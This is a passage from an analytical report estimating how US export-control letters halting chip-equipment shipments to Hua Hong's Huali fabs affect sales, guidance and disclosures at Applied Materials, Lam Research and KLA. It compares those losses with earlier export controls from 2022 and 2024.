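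Without 8a, the three companies' lost sales would reach "billions" only if Huali eventually converted all 40,000 wafers a month at Fab 6. At the same cost per wafer, they would miss about $2.1 billion of sales. The conversion would take years, and Huali has announced no such plan.

The lost services revenue could also be larger than the table shows. If the "other materials" in Freifeld's report include spare parts for all of Fab 6, the companies would lose business on the older lines too. The original tools there cost perhaps $4.6 billion, and the three companies' share would be $1.9 billion. If annual services revenue is 5% of that share, they would lose about $96 million a year for as long as the order stood. Within two years, the total would exceed the machine sales lost on the new line.

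The letters reportedly aim to stop shipments to Huali as a company, but it is also unclear which company that means. According to Hua Hong Semiconductor's reply, Huali Microelectronics owns the 65/55- and 40-nanometre business, and Shanghai Huali Integrated Circuit Manufacturing is a separate company in the group. News reports call both "Huali". If the letters restrict everything sent to either company, they also affect an older fab of 38,000 wafers a month, which might add another $50 million a year in services revenue.

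### Billions for an industry, little for one quarter

Dividing the losses by company and by quarter makes the two public claims much easier to reconcile. The table covers only machine sales and spreads the Fab 6 loss over the last three quarters of 2026 and the 8a loss over sixteen quarters.

| Company | Fab 6, total | Fab 6, per quarter | 8a, total | 8a, per quarter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
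| Applied | $63 million | $21 million | $1.75 billion | $109 million |
| Lam | $47 million | $16 million | $1.31 billion | $82 million |
| KLA | $22 million | $7 million | $0.61 billion | $38 million |

A loss of $7 million would be 0.2% of KLA's revenue in the March quarter, which a company could fairly call immaterial. The 8a loss would be about 1.1% of quarterly revenue, but it would begin only when the building was ready for machines. A fab still under construction in April might not have taken many machines until 2027. In that case, guidance for the next quarter would reflect almost none of the 8a loss, even if the eventual loss to all suppliers reached billions of dollars.

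So Freifeld's source and KLA could both be right. They were describing different groups of companies over different periods.

KLA's remark makes it less likely that Hua Hong was about to equip 8a at Nexchip's pace, over seven quarters. In that case KLA would have lost about $88 million a quarter, or 2.6% of its revenue, and "fairly immaterial" would be a strange description of that loss. Either large deliveries to 8a were not imminent, or KLA expected to sell the machines to someone else.

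Lam's China revenue fell by about $240 million in its weak June quarter. The Fab 6 scenario accounts for about $16 million of that. Adding lost service revenue for the whole building would bring the total to roughly $25 million, only about a tenth of the decline.

### Machines already delivered or sold to someone else

If Huali had already stockpiled machines for Fab 6, the suppliers would have lost very little in new orders from the halt. Chinese chipmakers have had reason since 2022 to buy American tools before they need them, and Huali knew that Washington wanted to stop the process it was developing. But a buyer may hold back the final payment until the supplier's engineers have installed a machine and shown that it works. If the letters stop that work, the suppliers may have to wait for money on stockpiled machines they shipped months earlier.

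Undelivered machines can often go to another customer. When a toolmaker has more orders than it can fill, the next buyer gets Hua Hong's machine sooner, and the company's total revenue hardly changes. Strong demand for chips, driven by AI, made this more likely in 2026. Some machines need changes before another fab can use them, and the supplier may have to return Hua Hong's deposit, but these costs are small compared with a lost sale.

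Some of the replacement demand may come from Hua Hong itself. TrendForce's *China’s 2nd-largest Foundry Hua Hong Unveils US$2B Wuxi Expansion* (2026) reported in September that the company was running at 102.8% of its capacity and planned a new line in Wuxi for 55,000 wafers a month. As far as is publicly known, American companies can still equip it. TrendForce put the whole project at about $2 billion, and if machines account for 75% of that, the three companies' normal share would be about $630 million. The Wuxi line doesn't strictly offset the loss, because Hua Hong might have built it anyway, but with it the group as a whole could buy more from Lam, Applied and KLA after the halt than before.

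The companies can redirect machines to other customers only while those customers are waiting for them. If demand for chip equipment weakened in 2027 or 2028, when 8a would have been buying, the companies would bear the full loss.

Licences could shrink it too. BIS put SMIC on its trade blacklist in 2020 with a permissive licensing policy and then approved exports of equipment to it, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future*. BIS could also approve exports to the older lines at Fab 6, but it is much less likely to do so for the 7-nanometre line, which prompted the letters.

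### Replacement by rival toolmakers

Hua Hong's other option is to buy the same kinds of machine from other suppliers, which could cause the longest-lasting part of the loss. Tokyo Electron is the most direct alternative to Lam and Applied because it sells both etching and deposition tools. SMIC split a 2020 order almost evenly between Applied and Tokyo Electron, so an advanced Chinese fab was already relying heavily on the Japanese company before the 2022 controls.

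US export controls seem to have pushed more business to foreign toolmakers. The House committee found that differences between American, Japanese and Dutch rules let these toolmakers sell to Chinese firms that American companies could not supply, according to ARY News' *US lawmakers call for broader ban on chipmaking tool sales to China*. The Standard's *US report says European giant others sell to Chinese military linked companies* reports that ASML and Tokyo Electron substantially increased their sales to restricted Chinese companies as Washington tightened its rules.

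The committee wanted broader bans, so it had a reason to emphasize such sales. Its totals also show that American companies were still selling to China. In 2024, China bought $38 billion of equipment from the five largest toolmakers, which include Lam, Applied and KLA, 66% more than in 2022.

ASML's sales to Hua Hong would not replace those of the three American companies, none of which makes lithography machines. They would help Hua Hong finish the fab with other suppliers' etching and deposition tools. If ASML could not deliver, 8a might never reach 35,000 wafers a month, and the American companies would have missed out on much of the $3.7 billion even without the halt. TrendForce's February article notes that existing limits on advanced equipment already made it uncertain whether China could expand as planned.

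Chinese toolmakers are weaker competitors today but have more to gain from the order. SiCarrier was already helping with Huali's 7-nanometre research. Advanced Micro-Fabrication Equipment (AMEC), a leading Chinese supplier of etching machines, announced a 3.5 billion yuan ($520 million) expansion of its Shanghai plant in August. The new building will produce etching tools as well as inspection and measurement systems, according to Yicai's *China's AMEC to Invest USD520 Million to Boost Chip Equipment Capacity* (2026). That puts AMEC in competition with both Lam and KLA. AMEC attributed the investment to general customer demand, and there is no evidence that the Hua Hong letters prompted it.

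A new toolmaker needs a working fab to find and fix faults in its machines, but most chipmakers are reluctant to risk production on untested equipment. A fab that has lost its American suppliers has less choice. TrendForce reported that JHICC, a Chinese memory maker on the US blacklist, had become an important place for domestic companies to test new machines on a running line. Fab 6 could become a similar test site for 7-nanometre tools, and machines proven there would be easier to sell to SMIC and other Chinese fabs that the letters don't cover.

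Replacement can also outlast the order, because fabs usually expand by buying more of the machines they already use. Engineers spend months adjusting a process to the particular machines on the line, and switching to a different make would mean repeating much of that work. Suppose Hua Hong equipped the first 10,000 wafers a month of capacity at 8a with Japanese and Chinese tools, and BIS then withdrew the letters. The remaining 25,000 would still be worth about $2.6 billion to Lam, Applied and KLA at their normal shares, but the three companies would be competing against suppliers whose machines were already running in the building.

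KLA is probably the hardest of the three to replace, because it has such a large share of its market and Chinese inspection tools are less developed. Lam and Applied already compete with Tokyo Electron and increasingly with AMEC. If the MATCH Act or a deal with Japan and the Netherlands brought allied export rules into line with American ones, Hua Hong would lose its best substitutes for American tools, and Chinese toolmakers would get the whole order.

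## What the companies told investors

Of the three companies, only KLA appears to have discussed its letter with investors. On 29 April its management said the effect on its forecasts for the June quarter and for 2026 was "fairly immaterial". Lam and Applied have warned about export licensing in general terms, but neither is known to have commented publicly on Hua Hong. In the two quarters after the letters, each company's sales beat the available forecasts.

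### Lam's forecast of 22 April

Lam reported its March-quarter results on Wednesday 22 April, the same week the Commerce Department sent the letters. It is unclear whether Lam had received one before its earnings call. Reuters published its story six days later, so analysts on the call had little chance to ask about Hua Hong.

Lam said nothing about the letters, but it did expect China revenue to decline in the June quarter, according to TIKR's *Lam Research Beats Q3 Estimates With $5.84B Revenue and Record EPS*. That revenue then fell by about $240 million. Lam probably prepared the forecast before it received a letter, because companies usually settle their guidance some days before they announce it. In that case, at least part of the fall would have happened anyway. If Lam already had the letter, the forecast may have allowed for lost sales to Hua Hong.

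Lam's view of Chinese demand hardly changed between January and April. In January it expected China to be flat in 2026 and to shrink as a share of revenue as other regions grew, according to the summary in StatementDog's *科林研發 (LRCX) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*. On 23 April, the broker KGI (2026) wrote that Lam still expected Chinese equipment spending to be flat or slightly up. Lam also raised its forecast for the global wafer fab equipment market to $140 billion, with possible upside, according to JBizNews' *Lam Research Q3 2026 Earnings Call*.

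KGI also noted that prepayments from Chinese customers had fallen. Chief financial officer Doug Bettinger said on the call that customer down payments were at their lowest in nearly four years, which TIKR attributed to a change in Lam's mix of leading customers. If Hua Hong had just placed large orders with Lam for 8a, deposits would more likely have been rising. This is weak evidence against such orders, since one customer's deposits could easily be too small to noticeably change the total. Low deposits were also a poor guide to Chinese sales, which jumped in the September quarter.

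Lam forecast total revenue of $6.2 billion to $7.0 billion for the June quarter. The midpoint was 9% above the $6.05 billion that analysts expected, by KGI's figures. The range was $800 million wide, about fifty times the $16 million a quarter that Lam might lose on the small 7-nanometre line at Fab 6. Lam could have learned of such a loss after issuing the forecast without needing to change it.

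### KLA's answer on 29 April

None of the three companies immediately responded to Freifeld's requests for comment for her 28 April story. On KLA's earnings call the next day, an analyst asked about the letter.

KLA's management said it was still reviewing the letter, according to MarketBeat's *KLA Q3 Earnings Call Highlights*. It called the impact on its June-quarter guidance and its comments about 2026 "fairly immaterial" and "contemplated in the guidance". The summary is machine-written and connects the letter to "Huawei-related restrictions" without mentioning Hua Hong, but the timing makes it very likely that this was the Hua Hong letter. Huawei's role in the 7-nanometre project could explain the description, or the software may have confused the two similar names.

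"Contemplated in the guidance" means that KLA had already allowed for the letter when it forecast revenue of $3.575 billion, plus or minus $200 million. By the earlier estimate, KLA might lose about $7 million a quarter at Fab 6. Even a loss ten times that size would fit well within the range. Barchart's *KLA Corporation's Q1 Earnings Call* reports that the forecast was roughly what analysts expected, so KLA apparently didn't need to surprise them with a large cut.

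KLA's remark also covered more than one quarter. In its comments about 2026, KLA agreed with an analyst that revenue for the year could be around $15 billion. Management therefore seems to have expected no large loss before the end of December, although it spoke only about a week after the letters went out and had not finished its review.

KLA's management said equipment spending in China had been "fairly flat" for several years and that it expected spending there to grow more slowly than in the rest of the world. KLA was therefore probably not counting on a surge of orders from a new Chinese fab.

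### Applied's forecast of 14 May

If Applied received a letter, it had about three weeks to study it before reporting results on 14 May. Its prepared remarks that day do not mention Hua Hong. In them, Applied raised its growth forecast for its semiconductor equipment business in calendar 2026 from over 20% to over 30%.

That increase is much larger than any plausible loss at Hua Hong. Applied's equipment sales were roughly $20 billion in 2025, so ten percentage points of growth equal about $2 billion in a year. Its estimated loss would be $63 million at Fab 6, or $1.75 billion over four years if 8a were a complete new fab. Neither loss would be visible from the change in the forecast alone.

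Applied's forecast of flat or slightly higher China sales is more relevant, but it gives only the net change. For example, Applied could have expected to lose $200 million in sales at Hua Hong and gain the same amount from other Chinese chipmakers.

In its quarterly filing, Applied Materials described export licensing as a general risk, in language that would apply to almost any Chinese customer. It forecast revenue of $8.95 billion for the July quarter, above analysts' estimate of $8.20 billion, according to Barchart's *5 Revealing Analyst Questions From Applied Materials's Q1 Earnings Call*.

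### Results from July to November

The companies' later results allow a comparison with what they forecast around the time of the letters and again in July.

| Company | Quarter ended | Midpoint of forecast | Actual revenue | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lam | 28 June | $6.60 billion | $6.72 billion | +$120 million |
| KLA | 30 June | $3.575 billion | $3.66 billion | +$85 million |
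| Applied | 26 July | $8.95 billion | $9.12 billion | +$170 million |
| Lam | 27 September | $8.10 billion | $8.22 billion | +$120 million |
| KLA | 30 September | $4.00 billion | $4.14 billion | +$140 million |

KLA had already subtracted the expected loss from its forecast, and Applied probably had too, so comparing their forecasts with their results doesn't show how much the letters cost them. The results do make it less likely that the losses were much larger than expected. If KLA's review had found a much bigger problem in May, strong sales elsewhere would have had to offset it for the company to report these results.

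KLA had a natural opportunity to correct its April answer on its next earnings call, on 28 July. *Q4 FY2026 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) contains no mention of Hua Hong or the letter by executives or analysts. Chief financial officer Bren Higgins raised KLA's forecast for the world equipment market in 2026 from more than $140 billion to the low $150 billions. He also predicted that KLA's revenue would be about 20% higher in the second half of the year than in the first.

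Higgins acknowledged that KLA was losing business because of export controls. He said KLA had gained market share even though competitors could ship to fabs in China "that we haven't been able to ship into", and that its share would otherwise be even higher. He didn't name the fabs. They may include Fab 6, but the US government had barred KLA from supplying other advanced Chinese fabs since 2022.

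Lam also reported in July. The summary in StatementDog's *科林研發 (LRCX) 2026 Q4 法說會逐字稿* lists risks including the fall in China revenue, uncertain future demand there, and a divergence between Chinese and international customers. The divergence could equally reflect export controls or different construction schedules. Lam still forecast total revenue of $8.1 billion for the September quarter, up more than 20% from the previous quarter.

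Lam made its strongest statement in its October filing, where it said licensing requirements had already reduced its China revenue. Lam was reporting a loss that had occurred, not just warning that a rule "could" hurt sales, but some or all of that loss may have come from older controls. Lam also said the requirements exposed it to more foreign competition, though it named no competitor, according to EconoTimes.

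Lam forecast revenue of $8.6 billion, plus or minus $400 million, for the December quarter. KLA forecast $4.5 billion to $4.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *KLA Revenue Climbs 28.9% as Company Forecasts $4.7 Billion Quarter* (2026). The midpoint would bring KLA's calendar 2026 revenue to about $15.9 billion, well above the figure its management discussed in April.

Applied's revenue rose again in the October quarter, to $10.41 billion, but the total doesn't separate Hua Hong from its other customers.

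### What the law requires companies to disclose

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, requires listed companies to report only specific events promptly, such as a bankruptcy or a change of auditor. Receiving an is-informed letter is not one of these events, but a company may report it voluntarily. Nvidia did so in April 2025, after the government imposed a licence requirement on its H20 chip, and warned investors of charges of up to $5.5 billion.

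Quarterly and annual reports have broader requirements. Management must describe known trends and uncertainties that are reasonably likely to materially affect revenue or profit, and must update its risk warnings when the risks change materially. If Lam or Applied judged the loss from Hua Hong immaterial, it could leave the letter out of its reports.

In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), the Supreme Court defined a fact as material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important. This legal test is looser than a fixed percentage. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Court added that a company should weigh the probability of an uncertain event against its likely size.

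The second test matters for 8a because nobody outside Hua Hong knows how large the fab will be. Suppose KLA thought there was a 30% chance that 8a would have become the full-size fab in the earlier estimate, which would mean $610 million in lost sales over four years. The expected loss would be about $183 million, or $46 million a year, which is about 0.3% of KLA's annual revenue of around $15 billion. The 30% is only an illustration, but even at 100% the loss would be only about 1% of annual revenue.

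Accountants often use 5% as a first check of whether an error in financial statements matters. In 1999 guidance, SEC staff accepted that as a starting point but warned against relying on it alone, since a small error can matter for other reasons. As a rough yardstick, 5% of the quarterly revenue each company forecast in the spring would be $179 million at KLA, $330 million at Lam and $448 million at Applied.

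Those amounts add up to more than $950 million a quarter. In principle, the three companies could together lose billions of dollars of sales in a year while each company's loss stayed below the 5% line and counted as "immaterial."

KLA's past disclosures suggest that its loss was well below 5% of its revenue. If Hua Hong had equipped 8a at Nexchip's pace, KLA would have lost $88 million a quarter. That is also under 5%, but KLA has put numbers on losses of similar size before. In October 2025 it estimated that extended export controls would cost it $300 million to $350 million, according to StatementDog's call transcript, *科磊 (KLAC) 2026 Q1 法說會逐字稿*. Spread over a year, that would be $75 million to $88 million a quarter.

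Lam did the same that month, saying it expected a new rule on affiliates of blacklisted companies to reduce its 2026 revenue by about $600 million, according to StatementDog's *科林研發 (LRCX) 2026 Q1 法說會逐字稿*. Neither company is known to have published a figure for the Hua Hong letters. They most likely considered the loss too small to need one, but they may also have found it too uncertain to estimate or preferred not to discuss sales to a single customer.

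KLA's answer deserves more weight than the other companies' silence because it carried more legal risk. Investors can sue a company for a false or misleading statement, so an executive who knew of a large loss would take a serious risk by calling it immaterial. Saying nothing is safer because the Supreme Court ruled in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024) that investors cannot sue under the main antifraud rule over a pure omission, which is information left out without making the company's other statements misleading.

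Forecasts also have some legal protection if the company identifies them as forecasts and gives meaningful warnings, which is why earnings calls begin with a standard caution. At the start of Applied Materials' *Q3 Fiscal 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), investor relations head Mike Sullivan said the remarks included forward-looking statements and referred listeners to the risks in the company's filings. KLA's April answer was partly a forecast, and management added that it was still reviewing the letter. KLA was therefore making a sincere estimate with limited information, and later losses wouldn't necessarily make the answer misleading.

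### When AI demand replaces a lost order

When a toolmaker has more orders than it can fill, losing a sale may not reduce its revenue right away. Suppose it can build 100 machines a quarter and has orders for 130. If it loses Hua Hong's order for one machine, it still ships 100 that quarter, and the number of orders left waiting falls from 30 to 29. The loss won't affect revenue until the company has worked through those waiting orders.

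KLA's customers were building fabs for AI processors and the memory chips that go with them, and Higgins said in July 2026 that KLA could have shipped more in the first half if it could have built more. Suppliers need 12 to 24 months to increase production of some of its components, especially optical ones. KLA's lead times averaged about 12 months and were as long as 18 to 24 months for certain products.

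KLA's backlog was about $12.5 billion at the end of June, or more than nine months of revenue at the June rate. The estimated $22 million loss at Fab 6 is less than 0.2% of the backlog. Even the $610 million for a full fab at 8a would be about 5%, and Hua Hong may not have placed most of those orders yet. Higgins said the backlog had grown fairly steadily over the previous couple of quarters, so any cancelled Hua Hong orders were too small to reverse its growth.

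He also said KLA manages the queue with "a lot of moving things around and juggling" as customers' needs change. KLA could probably redirect Hua Hong's machines fairly easily, because most demand for its tools came from advanced chipmaking, and a 7-nanometre line needs many of the same types of inspection tool.

The argument is weaker for Lam. KGI, TIKR and StatementDog describe a shortage of clean-room space, the filtered area of a fab where the machines stand, as a limit on equipment sales in 2026. A chipmaker without space can't take delivery of a machine meant for Hua Hong. If Lam had spare production capacity in the spring and its other customers had no room, it would have sold one machine fewer. KGI reported that chipmakers were finding more space inside existing buildings, which would have made it easier for Lam to find another buyer later in the year.

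KLA faced this limit as well. Its managers said in April that the industry could not spend much faster until chipmakers built fabs and equipped them with complete production lines. For both companies, replacing Hua Hong's orders depended on another customer having both the money and the free fab space for the tools at the right time.

Services revenue is harder to replace than a machine sale. If the letters stop KLA from maintaining the machines already at Fab 6, it can't transfer that maintenance contract to a fab in Taiwan. It can reassign the engineers, which would help somewhat because KLA said in April that it was short of installation and service staff. Higgins said 80% of service revenue comes from contracts, so a loss at Fab 6 would probably last as long as the restriction. The loss would still be small for KLA, which earned $820 million from services in the June quarter.

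### What the guidance leaves out after 2026

KLA's April remark covered only 2026, and most deliveries to 8a would probably have come later. An investor could therefore accept everything KLA said and still expect a substantial loss.

KLA's long lead times weaken that view somewhat. A customer that wanted ordinary KLA tools in early 2027 would have needed to order them by about April 2026, and earlier for the products with the longest waits. Management also said in April that it had "unprecedented demand visibility" and that customers were reserving production slots for the following year. If Hua Hong had booked a large first delivery for 8a by then, KLA would have known when it answered the analyst.

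But KLA's backlog and guidance would not reflect any loss on orders that Hua Hong had yet to place. The estimated purchases for 8a are spread over four years, and a fab usually buys tools in stages as its process improves. Huali was only making prototypes at 7 nanometres in March, so it had good reason to wait before ordering tools for tens of thousands of wafers a month.

Competitors could gain during those years. In July, Bank of America analyst Vivek Arya asked KLA whether Chinese suppliers might take a growing share of spending. Chief executive Rick Wallace replied that process control is difficult to enter because it involves many specialised products sold in small numbers. He added that KLA has 1,600 to 1,700 applications engineers who help customers use them. These are good reasons to expect KLA to keep its lead in fabs it can supply. They protect KLA less at Fab 6 and 8a, where Hua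 Hong may have to use a weaker Chinese tool because it can't get KLA's.

Even a lasting loss might never be visible in the companies' forecasts. In July, Higgins discussed a world equipment market of around $190 billion in 2027, which he described as growth in the mid-20s percent. If KLA grew by 25% from about $15.9 billion, it would add roughly $4 billion of revenue in one year. Its share of the estimated 8a loss would be about $150 million a year, so KLA could lose all of it and still report record annual revenue.

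## What earlier export controls cost the same companies

In late 2022 Applied, Lam and KLA forecast that new export rules would cost them a combined $4 billion to $6 billion in sales over roughly the next year. Applied's China revenue then stayed level, and Lam's fell by much less than the loss it had forecast. By 2024 all three were earning more in China than before the rules. The companies lost orders from the restricted fabs but made up for them with other sales, many to Chinese chipmakers.

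### The 2022 letters and the October rules

In the summer of 2022 the Commerce Department sent is-informed letters to the same three companies. Freifeld and Alper reported in *Biden to hit China with broader curbs* (2022) that the letters required the companies to get a licence before supplying Chinese factories that used processes below 14 nanometres. The previous limit was 10 nanometres, and SMIC was the only Chinese company then making 14-nanometre chips, according to Caixin's *U.S. Expands Ban on Sales of Chipmaking Gear to China* (2022).

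KLA chief executive Rick Wallace said at first that he didn't expect any significant impact, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Lashes China With Stricter Export Bans on Chip-Making Tech*. The company gave a similar answer in April 2026.

On 7 October 2022 BIS published rules that went much further. They restricted tools, parts and services for Chinese fabs making advanced memory chips as well as advanced processors, and they applied to every exporter. Less than three weeks later, KLA forecast that it would lose $600 million to $900 million of sales in 2023, according to Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript* (2026).

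Wallace may still have been right about the letter, since the much larger cost came from the rules. KLA was also talking about a letter when it called the effect "fairly immaterial" in 2026, which is little reassurance about any broader rule that might follow. A senior Commerce official told Freifeld and Alper in 2022 that the department generally tries to turn such letters into regulations, though it has not always done so under Trump.

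Lam expected the export controls to reduce its revenue by $2 billion to $2.5 billion in calendar 2023, according to MarketBeat's *Lam Research Q1 2023 Earnings Call Transcript*. That was 10% to 12% of its annual revenue at the time. In its *Q4 Fiscal 2022 Earnings Call* (2022), Applied Materials estimated that it would lose up to $2.5 billion in revenue in fiscal 2023, nearly a tenth of the previous year's total. It hoped to reduce the loss to between $1.5 billion and $2 billion, partly by obtaining licences.

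Applied's annual reports show China revenue of about $7.25 billion in both fiscal 2022 and fiscal 2023, and $10.1 billion in fiscal 2024. Lam's China revenue fell from about $1.5 billion in the September 2022 quarter to $850 million in the March 2023 quarter, then rose to nearly $1.7 billion by the September 2023 quarter. Its total for 2023 was about $4.9 billion, roughly $600 million less than in 2022. KLA's China revenue rose from about $2.7 billion in 2022, by Rhodium Group's count, to about $4.4 billion in 2024.

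The forecasts could still have been right despite these totals, because without the rules Applied might have earned well over $7.25 billion in China in fiscal 2023.

Applied's first few weeks under the rules show that strong business elsewhere can hide a loss. On 12 October, Applied Materials (2022) estimated that the rules would cost it $400 million, plus or minus $150 million, in the quarter ending on 30 October, and cut its revenue forecast for the quarter from $6.65 billion to $6.4 billion. The loss turned out to be about $280 million, but total revenue was $6.75 billion, above even the original forecast. The strong results after April 2026 therefore don't rule out lost sales to Hua Hong.

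The lost sales were also more profitable than average. Lam forecast that its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, would fall from 46% to 44.5% in the December 2022 quarter. Chief financial officer Doug Bettinger said Lam had lost "more profitable business from the China region". If sales to Hua Hong were also more profitable than average, the order will reduce profit somewhat more than the lost revenue suggests.

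### The December 2024 controls

On 2 December 2024 BIS added 140 companies, most of them Chinese, to its trade blacklist. It also required licences for more kinds of chipmaking equipment, including some made outside the United States.

KLA estimated that these controls would reduce its 2025 revenue by about $500 million, plus or minus $100 million. Machines accounted for roughly 70% of that and services for the rest, according to MarketBeat's *KLA Q2 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*. Chief financial officer Bren Higgins thought KLA might recover some of the sales if it got licences, but he didn't count on getting them because the government had been slow to process applications.

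Higgins expected KLA's sales in China to fall by around 20% in 2025, and China's share of its revenue to fall from 41% in 2024 to about 29%. The drop in sales would be roughly $900 million, and the controls would account for a little over half of it. KLA also expected Chinese chipmakers to buy less after two years of heavy investment.

KLA's sales in China held up better than it had forecast, at least in the second half of 2025. Belcourt (2026), a stock-research page, puts China's share of KLA's revenue at 39.5% in the September quarter and 30.2% in the December quarter. That is about $1.27 billion and $995 million. Higgins's January outlook implied about $870 million a quarter, so KLA's sales in China over those six months were roughly $500 million higher than expected. KLA had forecast losing about that much to the controls in the whole year.

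The controls affected KLA's order book more quickly. Its backlog fell by about $900 million in the December 2024 quarter, and Higgins attributed about half of the fall to orders that KLA removed because of the new rules, which BIS had issued only four weeks before the quarter ended. But KLA's backlog kept growing after the Hua Hong letters.

### The affiliates rule and its suspension

On 30 September 2025 BIS published a rule that extended the restrictions on blacklisted companies to businesses at least 50% owned by those companies. It suspended the rule for a year on 10 November 2025, during a trade truce with China.

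Applied said in an October 2025 filing that earlier export controls would cost it about $600 million in fiscal 2026. Lam gave the same figure for calendar 2026. KLA, also in October 2025, estimated its loss at $300 million to $350 million.

The rule was in force for only about six weeks, so later revenue can't show whether these forecasts were accurate. Applied's China revenue rose slightly in the quarter after the suspension, to $2.10 billion, and Lam's reached $2.89 billion in the September 2026 quarter. By then, both companies could sell to many of the affiliates they had expected to lose.

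The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended it to 10 January 2027 without giving a reason. On 9 November China also extended its own suspension of export controls on 16 US entities by two months. China's commerce ministry linked that decision to trade talks with Washington, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). The matching dates suggest the American extension was part of the same bargain.

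If BIS lets its suspension of the affiliates rule lapse in January, the companies could face losses like those they forecast in 2025. These would probably be separate from any losses from the halt on shipments to Fab 6 or 8a. Hua Hong and Huali were not under US trade sanctions in late April, so the rule would not restrict the two sites merely because Hua Hong owns them.

### KLA's $500 million and $300 million to $350 million

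Belcourt compares a loss of about $500 million in 2025 with one of $300 million to $350 million in 2026, and concludes that the cost of export controls to KLA is shrinking. Both figures are KLA's estimates, but they cover different restrictions.

The $500 million covers only the December 2024 controls. KLA gave the lower figure in October 2025, a month after BIS published the affiliates rule and shortly before BIS suspended it. KLA described that figure as the cost of extended export controls, so it was almost certainly in addition to the $500 million. If the affiliates rule had stayed in force, KLA would have lost sales to both sets of controls in 2026.

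Neither figure includes the effect of the Hua Hong letters, which came later. The estimated $300 million to $350 million reduction in KLA's 2026 sales was for a separate rule, which was suspended.

### Why China revenue held up

Applied calculated its $2.5 billion forecast of lost sales by adding up existing orders from affected Chinese-owned customers, as chief financial officer Brice Hill explained in Insider Monkey's *Applied Materials, Inc. (NASDAQ:AMAT) Q4 2022 Earnings Call Transcript*. KLA used its backlog and expected orders in much the same way. Neither subtracted what it might earn by selling the same machines to other customers. The companies' forecasts were not meant to predict their total sales in China.

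Many Chinese chipmakers could keep buying equipment because the 2022 rules still let them make older types of chip. Hill expected some customers to change their technology to stay within the limits. A meaningful part of KLA's China business was already in older generations, and the rules did not focus on this investment, according to its October 2022 shareholder letter (KLA, 2022). By April 2023, KLA was seeing more spending on such chips than it had expected, including in China (Export Compliance Daily, 2023).

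KLA had also held back some shipments that turned out to be legal. It resumed them after the US government clarified its rules, about six months after BIS published the rules. Sales to foreign-owned plants in China also continued. Samsung and SK Hynix received one-year waivers, according to *US chip ban on China may cost Lam Research a staggering US$2.5bn* (Kaur, 2022).

Fear of further controls probably led some customers to buy early. Belcourt suggests that rush orders explain KLA's unusually high China share in the September 2025 quarter, which ended just as BIS published the affiliates rule. The timing is consistent with this, but a few large deliveries could have produced the same result. Early purchases also reduce later ones, so they mostly delay a loss.

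Other customers took some of the machines. In October 2022 KLA expected to redirect tools that were in short supply, even though it was planning for the world equipment market to shrink by about 20% in 2023.

A toolmaker's total sales in China could also grow while it permanently lost a customer to a competitor. According to a letter from two Democratic members of Congress, Lofgren and Padilla (2024), Lam had to leave its machines at the Chinese memory maker YMTC in late 2022, and Tokyo Electron quickly developed similar technology to replace it. Both members represent California, home to all three toolmakers, so they had reason to emphasise the damage.

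### What could happen again with Hua Hong

The 2022 restrictions depended on what a fab made, but the Hua Hong letters reportedly name the sites. Under the 2022 rules, a chipmaker could keep its suppliers by choosing a less advanced process. Under the letters, the American companies might still need a licence to equip Huali's new line at Fab 6 even if Huali converted it to 28-nanometre chips. Hua Hong can still spend on older chips elsewhere, as with its planned expansion in Wuxi.

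Any stockpiling by the two sites had to happen before the letters arrived in April. Other Chinese fabs can still buy early for fear of wider controls. Those purchases would make the halt look less costly in 2026 and Chinese sales look weaker later.

A clarification is also less likely to let shipments resume than it was in 2022. Suppliers then had to work out which Chinese customers the rules covered, whereas a letter naming two sites settles most of that question. They may still be unsure which parts and materials it restricts. Neither site has a waiver like those for Samsung and SK Hynix, because Hua Hong is Chinese.

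The companies should be able to sell the machines to other customers more easily than in 2022, when they were preparing for a downturn and had billions of dollars of orders to replace. Demand was growing quickly in 2026, and a year's sales to even a complete fab at 8a would have been far smaller than the sales the companies expected to lose in 2023.

| Company | Forecast loss from the October 2022 rules, first year | Estimated loss at Fab 6, one year | Estimated loss at 8a, average year |
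| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Applied | up to $2.5 billion | $63 million | $440 million |
| Lam | $2 billion to $2.5 billion | $47 million | $330 million |
| KLA | $600 million to $900 million | $22 million | $150 million |

The Hua Hong columns count only machine sales and use the two earlier scenarios, a small 7-nanometre line at Fab 6 and a complete new fab at 8a. KLA's estimated loss at 8a is less than a third of the $500 million a year it expected to lose to the December 2024 controls.

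Service income is the part of the loss least likely to return quickly. KLA's management said in January 2025 that losing access to a fab immediately cuts off service income from the machines there. Management expected other fabs to add the missing capacity and need maintenance for it, but only over the very long run. Services made up about 30% of KLA's estimated loss that year, or $150 million.

Services make up only about 5% of the loss in the Fab 6 scenario because the scenario counts only the new line. The service loss would be larger if the letters also cover the older lines, and KLA's experience is a reason to take that risk seriously.

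Tokyo Electron could also replace Lam at Fab 6, as it did at YMTC.

### Applied's settlement and the cost of a mistake

Companies can also lose money to penalties for shipments that violate export controls. On 11 February 2026, about ten weeks before the Hua Hong letters, Applied agreed to pay BIS $252.5 million over shipments to China between November 2020 and July 2022. Applied Materials (2026) attributed the alleged violations to a misunderstanding of how the regulations applied. The Justice Department and the SEC closed their related investigations without taking action.

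The maximum civil penalty for an export violation is normally twice the value of the transaction, so the shipments were probably worth at least $126 million. Reuters reported in 2023 that prosecutors were investigating equipment that Applied sent to SMIC through South Korea without licences. That history gives Applied a strong reason to be careful about supplying Hua Hong from its overseas plants, even if the wording of its letter seems to allow it.

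The settlement cost Applied four times the $63 million in machine sales it might lose at Fab 6. The difference in profit is larger, because a company that loses a sale also avoids the cost of making the machine. If half of the $63 million were gross profit, Applied would lose about $32 million in profit, an eighth of what it paid BIS.

Applied also agreed to internal audits of its export compliance and to maintain training and reporting systems, according to Applied Materials' *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026). The suspended order denying it export privileges is the more serious threat, because Applied depends heavily on foreign customers. It earned only $830 million of its $6.75 billion in revenue in the United States in the October 2022 quarter, according to TelecomLead's *Applied Materials expects $2.5 bn hit from China export curb*. Even a denial order limited to certain products could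 cost it far more than losing all its business with Hua Hong.

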